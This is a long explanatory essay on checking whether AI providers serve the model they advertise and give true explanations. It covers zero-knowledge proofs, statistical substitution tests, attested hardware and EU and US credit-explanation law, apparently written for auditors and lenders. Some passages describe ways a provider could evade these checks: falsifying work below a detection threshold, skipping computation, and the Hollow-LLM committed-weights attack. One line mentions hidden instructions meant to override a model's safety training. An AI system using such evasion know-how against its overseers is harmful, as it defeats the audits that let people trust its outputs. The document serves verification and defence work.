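One suggested defence is a proof of training, which would show that the committed weights came from a stated procedure. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this is much harder than proving an output, because training is long and often random. The same survey describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either. An auditor who knew the procedure could see whether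 it rewarded innocent-looking explanations. Even a procedure that did not could produce an unfair model if the training data recorded years of unfair refusals.

The proof also covers only the model's output for a particular input. The applicant would need to check that the input matches her application, since the proof could be valid even if the lender entered the wrong income. She would also need to know that the lender followed the model's decision. If a loan officer overruled an approval, or a filter rejected her form before it reached the model, the proof doesn't cover the real reason for her refusal.

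### Proving a property directly

A lender that wants to know whether the model uses age could ask the provider to prove that changing an applicant's age never changes the decision, without needing an explanation of any one refusal. For the credit model, a circuit could check every pair of applicants who differ only in age, and the proof would fail because age changes some decisions. But the provider could prove, without revealing anything else about the rule, that savings never change the decision.

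Real models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. FairProof (Yadav, Chowdhury, Boneh and Chaudhuri, 2024) certifies the fairness of confidential neural networks. *Certified but Private* (2026) is an attempt to make zero-knowledge proofs of neural-network guarantees work at larger scale.

A provider can also prove a statistic, such as its model's accuracy or demographic-parity gap, which is the difference in approval rates between two groups. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the credit model approves half of those under 60 and none of those over 60, so the gap is 1/2. That number is far more useful to a lender worried about age discrimination than the string of zeros above. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes ezDPS, which lets a provider prove how accurate its committed model is on public data.

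Proofs of fairness statistics have been used on much larger models than ExpProof has. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) report in *ZK-SR117* that FairZK handles models with tens of millions of parameters. It works from the parameters and summary statistics, so it doesn't have to prove the model's output for every person in the data.

Their own design is for US banks, which have to satisfy supervisors without handing over customers' records. They tested it on 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, using a model with about five parameters. A single circuit that added up all the results overflowed after a few thousand applications, so they split the data into 32 batches and proved each one separately. Each proof took less than four seconds, and all 32 took about two minutes. The combined gap was within 0.0029 of the true figure for the full test data. They also proved a measure of calibration,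 which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, in about 15 seconds per batch.

A fairness statistic depends on its data as much as a Shapley value does. If the bank providing the credit model measured the gap only among low-income applicants, both groups' approval rates would be zero, and the bank could honestly prove a gap of zero. Uddin and colleagues propose that a random string from outside the bank should determine which applications go into the test. Their experiment used a fixed, published string, and they have not yet built the part that proves the bank followed it or a separate commitment to the model's weights.

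Bad data can spoil the statistic even when nobody is cheating. In the mortgage records, the software read a placeholder code as an ordinary number, which distorted the fairness gap and disrupted the proofs. Uddin and colleagues found the cause and published a cleaning rule. Sampling error remains, so if the proven gap is very close to a supervisor's limit, the proof alone can't show which side of the limit the true gap is on. Uddin and colleagues treat the comparison with the limit as a statistical test and work out how many applications a supervisor would need for a given level of confidence.

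The refused applicant gains less from this than the lender does, because a small gap between groups doesn't tell her why the model refused her or what she could change.

### Checking attributions without repeating the work

Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when the model is secret. In other cases, the client could in principle repeat a calculation but lacks the computing resources. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, study this problem for data attribution, which gives every training example a score for its influence on an output. Good scores predict how the output would change if the developer trained the model on a different subset of the examples. Computing them can take a great deal of processing, and one earlier project trained three million small image networks to get them.

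Karchmer and colleagues show that a verifier can't adequately check the scores just by training a model on each of some random subsets and measuring how well the scores predict the results. Suppose a developer pays people for their data in proportion to the scores, and halves every score to save money. The halved scores predict less well, but the verifier may not notice, because an error of 0.22 could look acceptable to someone who doesn't know that the best possible scores have an error of 0.022.

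Their protocol therefore compares the error of the supplied scores with the lowest error that any scores could achieve. The verifier can estimate this minimum without finding the best scores. Working alone, it would have to train a number of models proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the margin it will accept. If it sends the developer one message and spot-checks the reply, the number is proportional to 1/ε² instead. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of 0.05 would then require 400 models rather than 8,000. Neither number grows with the number of training examples. If the developer cheats, the verifier very probably either detects it or still gets nearly optimal scores.

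The client of a hosted model can't use this protocol to check training-data scores, because the verifier needs the training data and has to train models itself. But Karchmer and colleagues point out that their results cover any set of scores that adds up the effects of yes/no choices. Scores for input features can take that form if each choice is whether to keep a feature or replace it. The lender would then send a query wherever the original protocol trains a model. At one cent each, 400 queries would cost $4, and the number of queries needed would not grow with the number of features.

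The lender would learn only that the scores are nearly as good as a linear explanation can be. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, even the best linear fit to the credit model, with a constant term, is off by 1/4 on every output. The provider still answers the queries, so without a commitment the lender would not know whether all the answers came from the same model.

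## Checking which model the provider is running

An explanation is useful to the lender only if it describes the model that made the decision. The provider promises to keep running the advertised model, but the lender needs evidence of this from a source other than the explanation.

Providers have ordinary reasons to run a different model from the one they promised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a smaller model costs less to run, and that a busy service may send requests to whichever version has spare capacity. Providers can also save money less noticeably through quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. A quantised model is not the model the customer chose, but it usually gives similar answers, so the customer may not notice.

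### Explanations and names as evidence

The lender could compute attributions when it first tests the service, compute them again later with the same settings, and treat any difference as a sign of a new model. This can reveal changes that don't show up in the model's decisions. For example, the two models that Bordt and colleagues trained on diabetes records usually made the same prediction for a patient but could have quite different SHAP values.

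Matching attributions prove much less. Suppose the provider replaces the credit model with one that approves everyone under 60, whatever their income. When the refused applicant is compared with a high-income applicant under 60, both models give age a Shapley value of −1 and the other features 0. But the models' decisions differ for every low-income applicant under 60. An attribution computed from queries can't contain more information than the answers to those queries, so the lender would do better to compare the answers directly.

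The lender can easily check the credit model by recording its decisions for all eight kinds of applicant, then resubmitting the same applications from time to time and comparing the results. For a real model, the lender can resubmit a random sample. As with paired tests, 459 applications give a 99% chance of noticing a new model that decides 1% of cases differently.

Language models are harder to check because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Asking a model what it is reveals little about which version is running. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to several open-weight models and to quantised copies. The answers named at most the model family and its developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or quantisation, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers told three models in the system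 prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models' answers became much less reliable for identifying them. A provider writes the system prompt, so it can choose the name its model gives.

### Comparing the text of answers

A better approach is to compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the advertised model. If the model is open-weight, the client or an auditor can download and run it. They can then test statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

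Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a test of this in 2024, which they called model equality testing. As Cai and colleagues describe it, the tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference copy, with the same settings, and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let k be that count, x and x′ two answers from the reference copy, and y and y′ two answers from the service. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

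MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average. It is zero if the service's answers resemble the reference answers as much as each set resembles itself. To rule out chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

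Suppose the answers are single words, and the reference copy returns "refuse" half the time while the service returns it 90% of the time. The three averages are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.5, so MMD² is 0.32. If the provider uses the other model for only 20% of requests, the service returns "refuse" 58% of the time, and MMD² falls to 0.0128. This is one twenty-fifth of the earlier value, because MMD² is proportional to the square of the share of requests sent to the other model.

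Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. Their test compared Llama models with 70 billion parameters to versions quantised to 8 bits, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. When the quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected it about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when the quantised version supplied every answer.

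Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once, so that it resembles normal traffic. It works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the service and keep the answer.
2. Generate 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference copy.
3. Score every answer by how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood, averaging the logarithms of those positions.
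4. Record the share of reference answers that score below the service's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Repeat with 100 different prompts.

If the service runs the advertised model, the recorded share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test measures departures from this with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n prompts and the shares sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, it is

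ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

Four shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost evenly spread and give 0.023. Shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all in the upper half, give 0.383. At one cent a request and 60 requests a minute, the 100 requests in the full test would cost $1 and take less than two minutes. The tester must also generate 10,000 short answers with the reference copy.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 queries for each. The figures below are detection rates averaged as the share of substituted answers rises from none to all. A test that only raised false alarms would score about 0.05.

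| Advertised model and substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral (7 billion), 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit versions of a model, but larger changes in behaviour are much easier to detect. When the researchers added hidden instructions meant to override a model's safety training, the rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895. They have not tried it against a provider who knows how the test works.

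Two other methods also fail to detect quantised models. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to tell models apart by their writing style, with about 98% accuracy for different models and 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. When Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell models from their quantised copies, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores hardly differed either. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%.

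The small effect on benchmarks is somewhat reassuring for a client that cares only about average quality. It is less reassuring for the lender, which may have tested the original model for age discrimination and can't assume that a compressed version would give the same result.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities allow a much stronger test when a service reports them. Suppose the advertised model gives "refuse" a probability of 90% and a quantised copy gives it 88%. A tester who can see the probabilities needs only one answer to detect the difference, while a tester who sees only the words would need about 1,850 answers for an 80% chance of noticing it.

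The tester has to allow for some variation. Cai and colleagues found that one model's probabilities changed slightly when they ran it on a different chip or with different software. Checking for identical wording failed for the same reason. Even with random sampling switched off, commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those of a local copy.

In March 2025, seven of the eleven services in Cai and colleagues' survey reported token probabilities, some for only one token at each position. Providers have reason to be cautious. Researchers had shown that fuller outputs could reveal parts of a secret model's structure, and several large providers then removed or restricted the feature involved.

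A dishonest provider can mix models, answer test queries differently when it recognises them, or withhold information. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based only on the service's responses both works in every setting and holds up against a determined provider.

### What tests have found at live services

Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial services that hosted the same open-weight models. As a control, they ran each model on a different chip from the one that produced the reference answers, and their test rarely reported a difference. The figures show how often it did so for each service:

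| Model | Where it ran | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Control | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | Nebius | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | Novita | 98.8% |
| Mistral | Control | 5.8% |
| Mistral | Hugging Face | 18.8% |
| Gemma 2 | Control | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 | Nebius | 31.2% |

Both Llama services clearly behaved differently from the reference copy, and the model equality test also detected a difference. This is good evidence of a difference, but not that the providers substituted another model. The same model might behave differently because of another number format, another prompt template or a software bug.

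The Mistral result shows how easily a tester could wrongly accuse a provider. The model equality test reported a difference at Hugging Face every time until the researchers restored a space that the service had left out at the start of each answer. The rate then fell to 21.1%. A provider can also serve the wrong model by accident. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models, whose server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running.

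These tests need a reference copy of the model, which clients of a closed model don't have because the provider keeps the weights secret. A client can instead save answers from when it evaluated the service and use them as the reference sample for the model equality test. This would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it ever ran the advertised model.

### Fingerprints of the computation

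A cooperative provider can supply evidence from the model's activations, which depend on its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reviews several systems that use this evidence. One of these, TOPLOC, records the largest activations near the end of the network, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and checks that the same values appear, within a tolerance for differences between chips.

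DiFR can compare compressed activations in a similar way, or it can have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. A language model picks each token partly at random, and the seed fixes the random part, so an honest provider and the verifier should nearly always pick the same tokens. According to Song, DiFR ranks a 4-bit model as more suspicious than the original over 99.9% of the time. SVIP trains a small additional model on the activations, and the verifier checks that model's output. SVIP misses fewer than 5% of substitutions and raises false alarms in fewer than 3% of honest cases.

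These methods are far more sensitive than tests of the text, but the verifier needs the model's weights and the entire input. The client of a closed model has neither. Even with an open-weight model, a hidden system prompt would stop the client from repeating the calculation. The client could instead ask the provider for a signed receipt naming the model, but Song objects that the receipt is only a statement by the party whose honesty is in question.

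### Attested hardware

Remote attestation replaces the provider's signature with one from a chip. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on server processors. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a measurement of the software inside it, a short string that would change if the software did. Code inside the environment then hashes the client's request and the model's answer. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the hashes, and the client compares the measurement with the one it expects.

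This protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced tokens per second by 2.9% and raised the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced speed by about 15%.

The client has to trust several other parties instead of the provider. Song says the client must trust the chip maker's signing keys, firmware and defences against side channels (leaks through effects such as timing). Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that nobody attacks the machine physically, which is a large assumption when the provider owns the building. The method also works only on particular chips, and Song notes that these do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

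The client also needs to know which measurement to expect. If the model has open weights and runs on public software, the client can work this out itself. If the model is closed, the client can't connect the measurement to a particular model unless an auditor who has seen the weights vouches for it. Without an auditor, matching measurements can still show that the provider is running the same software this week as last week.

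A measurement taken at the start can miss later changes. Someone who exploits a flaw in the software could replace the weights after the measurement, or redirect requests to a smaller model loaded in the same environment. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system called EVOLVE to detect such changes. A monitor inside the environment checks attempts to write to memory or to jump to another part of the program. If anything other than the requested model tries to change the answer, the signed report records a violation. In their tests, a request took 1.07 times as long with a decision tree and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. The lender's credit model is about that size, so monitoring it would be practical, but the results don't show how much monitoring would slow down a large language model.

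### Proofs of inference

A provider can avoid relying on the chip maker by sending a zero-knowledge proof that each answer came from committed weights. The obstacle is the cost of making the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collect figures that include these:

| System | Model | Reported cost of proving |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
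| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) | One minute for up to 174 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One second for 53 tokens |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures are not directly comparable because they come from different hardware and security levels. The last figure also calls for some caution because it comes from a company blog post that was not peer-reviewed and implies a speed 18 times DeepProve's on a model 250 times larger.

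Proofs are slow partly because they use whole-number arithmetic on numbers up to 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The provider must also account for every intermediate value. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids most of this work by having the provider commit to all the intermediate values and later reveal a few of them. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the faster proof exposes some weights and activations, and it relies on an assumption about models, called separability, instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions.

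Song's more basic criticism is that earlier systems prove the wrong calculation. A commercial service uses floating-point arithmetic, with rounding errors that depend on the chip and software, but earlier proofs cover a whole-number approximation of the model. On a long text, the approximation and the served model can produce different words, and an honest provider then can't prove the answer it sent. This failure also leaks information, because it depends on the model's hidden activations. *Sable* (2026) addresses the mismatch by proving the output of its own serving software bit for bit, which took about 92 seconds in one test configuration. Its zero-knowledge mode does not exist yet, so it is not ready for providers that keep their weights secret.

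FlashProve-Next aims to leave the provider's normal service as it is. It shares a name with FlashProve, an earlier system by other researchers, which Song describes as the most efficient full proof available. The newer system has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens.
2. The model answers as usual while software records its intermediate values.
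3. The provider commits to that record, and a random process selects parts of the calculation and some of the tokens.
4. The provider proves that the selected parts match the committed model, within the rounding error that honest hardware could produce.

If half the work is wrong, the chance that 51 random checks all miss it is less than one in a quadrillion. The chance has to be that small because a dishonest provider could retry privately until the selection of checks favoured it. In the version that Song timed in most detail, the client supplies the random seed after the provider has committed. The system then makes 51 checks on each of three groups: prompt processing, answer generation, and token choice.

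The guarantee covers only cheating above a set threshold. At the default setting, a provider could falsify just under half the work in each group, on every answer, and always pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much checking. Song argues that realistic cheating affects nearly all the work. In a test on a small model, replacing it with another made 82% of the work fail when Song counted each operation separately. When Song also counted operations that depended on a failed one, all of it failed. For 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model, the share was 68% by the first count and 100% by the second.

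A provider could still skip some computation undetected. With a 32,000-token input, a provider that knew exactly which earlier words mattered least could ignore them and skip up to 55% of the computation while keeping its results within the permitted rounding error. Recording one more value for each step reduces this to 37%. Song measured these savings assuming perfect knowledge, but a real provider would have to guess which words to ignore.

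An honest provider can also fail the check. Under one default setting of PyTorch, a common AI library, most of the results Song examined in two operations fell outside the permitted error. Changing the setting fixed the problem and slowed the service by less than 3%.

Qwen3 with 600 million parameters took 5.5 seconds to generate an answer, and proving it took 570 seconds. The proof was 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor verified it in about 11 seconds. Song's run on a model with 4 billion parameters took 273 seconds but used six random checks instead of 153, so it tests the software more than the guarantee. A much faster result for a 30-billion-parameter model covers only one component, uses public weights, and does not connect the calculation to the answer the client received.

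Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. This would still require about as much computation as running the service. A provider that substituted the model in 100 answers would have a 63% chance of being caught.

These measurements are Song's own, but others should be able to confirm them by repeating them with the published code and benchmark records. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, has verified parts of the theory, but not that the software implements the theory correctly or that the faster version keeps everything secret.

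### Bills for hidden reasoning

A provider that serves the advertised model can still overcharge by overstating the number of hidden reasoning tokens. None of the tests of visible text would detect this.

With an open-weight reasoning model, the client can run the same prompts on its own copy and compare the average trace length with the average number of reasoning tokens billed. Suppose traces average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500. A 10% overcharge can't be detected from one request, but over 400 requests the billed average would be four standard errors too high. The client would need to know the system prompt and the reasoning settings, since either can change how long the model reasons.

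For a closed model, the client can't generate reference traces, so CoIn relies on a trusted auditor. Attested software could count the tokens and include the total in its signed report. FlashProve-Next includes the usage figures in the statement the provider proves, and it treats hidden reasoning as part of the calculation. It also commits the provider to its hidden prompts, so the provider can't quietly tell the model to reason less. But the default threshold applies here too, so in principle almost half the tokens on the bill could be ones that the model's own rule would not have chosen.

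A correct count also doesn't show that the client needed all the reasoning it paid for. A provider could choose a model or a prompt that produces long traces, commit to it openly and bill for every token.

### Open-weight and closed models

The name of a closed model refers to whatever its developer decides to serve under that name. If a cloud company resells the model, its client could compare the company's commitment with one that the developer publishes. If the developer is also the provider, the client can use a commitment only to check that the model has stayed the same. The model might not be the large one that the client would expect from the price. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack of Gong, Liu and Li, in which a provider commits to a network that looks large but has weights chosen to make most of its computation trivial.

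Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but that their readiness depends on the cooperation of the company deploying the model. Several of the checks below also require that cooperation.

| Check | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Shows the model family at most, and the provider can change the answer | The same |
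| Comparing text | Finds large changes with a reference copy, but often misses 8-bit versions and partial substitution | Finds changes since the client saved its own sample |
| Token probabilities | The strongest test of outputs, if the service reports them | Can show changes since an earlier record, if the service reports them |
| Activation fingerprints or a shared seed | Very sensitive, if the provider cooperates and the verifier knows the whole input | Only an auditor with the weights can use them |
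| Remote attestation | The client can work out the expected measurement if the software is public | Shows that the software is unchanged, but an auditor must say which model it contains |
| Proof of inference | Can tie an answer to the public weights, at high cost | Can tie an answer to a committed model, at high cost |
| Checking the bill for hidden reasoning | The client can compare average trace lengths with its own copy | Needs an auditor, attested software or a proof |

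## What the law requires and what an auditor with access can add

Many checks on a closed model need the provider's cooperation, which the law can sometimes compel. The law can also give the refused applicant, who can't test the model herself, a right to an explanation. Which firm owes her that explanation depends on the country and on who makes the decision.

In the European Union, the main rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. US lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it.

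| Rule | Who owes the information | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, meaning the firm that decides why and how to use personal data | The decision subject | The logic of an automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider of a high-risk system | The firm that uses the system | How to interpret and use the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The firm that uses the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
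| Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | The specific principal reasons for a refusal |

### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the firm must let the person give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

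In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score indicating very good credit. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

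The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so an accurate description of some other procedure would not be enough. If the company had calculated two different results, it had to explain the difference and how it had reached the one the operator used.

The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An explanation is required even when the system is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A client with query access can test such an explanation, but the provider can still choose which of several true explanations to send.

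The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was accurate. Its expert thought she would need her own data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have compared her treatment with other people's.

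The Court's answer does not guarantee CK all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets defeat the right of access. The staff of supervisory authorities have a duty of secrecy, which weakens a provider's argument that any disclosure would help its competitors. A regulator or judge who receives the information can compare the explanation with the model even if CK can't.

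The duty fell on the scoring company, even though the phone operator had refused the contract, because of an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). The Court had held there that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score. Providers that sell scores may therefore owe explanations directly to the people they score, even those who have never heard of them.

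### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of a system and its deployer, the firm that uses it, which in the loan example is the lender. Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, information relevant to explaining its output. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

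Article 13 was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed it. The legislators argued that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Until December 2027, a lender can't rely on Article 13 to get information about a credit model.

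Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain high-risk systems the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply where Article 22 of the GDPR does not because a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The revised *Article 113* makes the Act as a whole apply from 2 August 2026 but postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on that wording it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk.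 A lender could therefore argue that its credit model is not yet high-risk in law, and so it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

US lenders have long had to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because its relevance is hard to see, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Another law requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit score, but these don't replace the reasons for refusal, so a lender that uses another company's score can't meet its duty just by passing on the factors that came with it.

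"No savings" would therefore be an unlawful explanation from the lender in the example, because the credit model never scores savings. The true reason, age, would also be a legal problem, because the same Act generally prohibits age discrimination. US courts have reasoned that requiring lenders to explain their decisions will discourage them from discriminating. That effect is much weaker if a lender can give an innocent reason that nobody checks.

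The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied the rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate such explanations. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to choose reasons from its sample checklist when none of them was accurate. Mogilnicki and Stein objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular conflicted with the law and created uncertainty.

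The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the compliance burden, and complained that many past documents had gone beyond the law. But the National Consumer Law Center observes in its summary of the notice that the CFPB did not dispute the conclusions of any particular document. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". A year later, the Center's library still listed the 2022 circular as withdrawn.

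The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific, accurate reasons. The CFPB may also have restated how this applies to models that lenders can't interpret. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, reports that the regulator issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, and that under it an "uninterpretable" model is no excuse for failing to give such reasons. The reported number and content are very close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a lender should obtain the new circular itself before relying on the column.

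The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which changes the notice of reasons. One eliminates the effects test, under which a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group. If a model used postcode in place of race, a refused applicant could no longer rely on that test under Regulation B, but she would still have a right to know that her postcode was a principal reason for the refusal.

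### What a firm that rents a model can demand

The lender must explain decisions that only the provider can fully examine. FedFin's *How Adverse Is This?* (2022), a consultancy's summary of the first CFPB circular, pointed out that lenders owed thorough notices even if they had no authority over the third-party model that decided the outcome. Regulation B imposes this duty but gives the lender no right to information from the provider, so the lender has to get that right by contract.

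European law helps the lender more. If the provider only processes applicants' data on the lender's behalf, the lender is the controller and owes the explanation under the GDPR. Article 28 then requires a contract that obliges the provider to help the lender respond to applicants' requests, supply information showing that it meets its duties as a processor, and allow audits. However, these audits cover how the provider handles personal data, and a provider could dispute whether they extend to a model's weights.

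To prepare for complaints from applicants, a lender should negotiate for a record of each application's input and the model version that handled it. The provider should also keep every version it has used, so that the old model can be rerun on the old application. US applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a provider that updates its model several times a year could easily have deleted the relevant version by then. The contract can also let the lender send test queries and bring in an auditor, require notice of changes, and specify the explanation method. If the provider must compensate the lender for any false reason it supplies, it has a financial interest in supplying accurate ones.

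A large bank may be able to obtain these terms from a specialist credit company. A small lender that uses a general-purpose language model will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms. If those terms don't let it give accurate reasons for refusing applicants, the lender can rent a different model or make the decision with a rule it can read. Regulation B doesn't allow the lender to refuse applicants first and find a plausible reason afterwards.

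### Whether punishment can replace verification

The bouncer problem shows that someone who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether it is the real one. A lawyer could reply that this hardly matters. Most readers of a company's accounts can't check them either, but the accounts are still useful because auditors can inspect the records and lying about them is an offence. Similarly, an applicant could rely on an explanation she can't verify if a court or regulator could compare it with the model and punish a false one.

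This is a strong reply, because the impossibility results limit what someone can learn from explanations or queries. They don't apply to an investigator who can obtain the model and the records of its use. A credible threat of inspection could also make providers honest in cases that nobody investigates.

The threat works better against a firm that lies often. Suppose one refused applicant in 1,000 complains, a regulator examines half of the complaints, and it detects 90% of the false explanations it examines. The chance of detection for one false explanation is then

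0.001 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.00045,

or about one in 2,200. If cases are independent, a firm that sends 1,000 false explanations has a 36% chance of detection, and one that sends 10,000 has a 99% chance. An applicant who receives the only false explanation a firm ever sends gets much less protection.

Under the GDPR, a company that violates a person's rights of access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A false explanation can violate those rights because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. Under the AI Act, firms can also be fined for giving misleading information to the authorities. In the US, an individual who sues a private lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

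The right to an explanation can be hard to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information or to justify withholding it. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so. The city thought the company had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK had to sue again, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. That was more than five years after the original ruling, longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract. The case then returned to Vienna for a decision.

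CK's case was also unusually easy to notice, because her very good credit score didn't fit a refusal on credit grounds. A provider that wanted to mislead her would have given her a reason consistent with the refusal, and she might never have complained.

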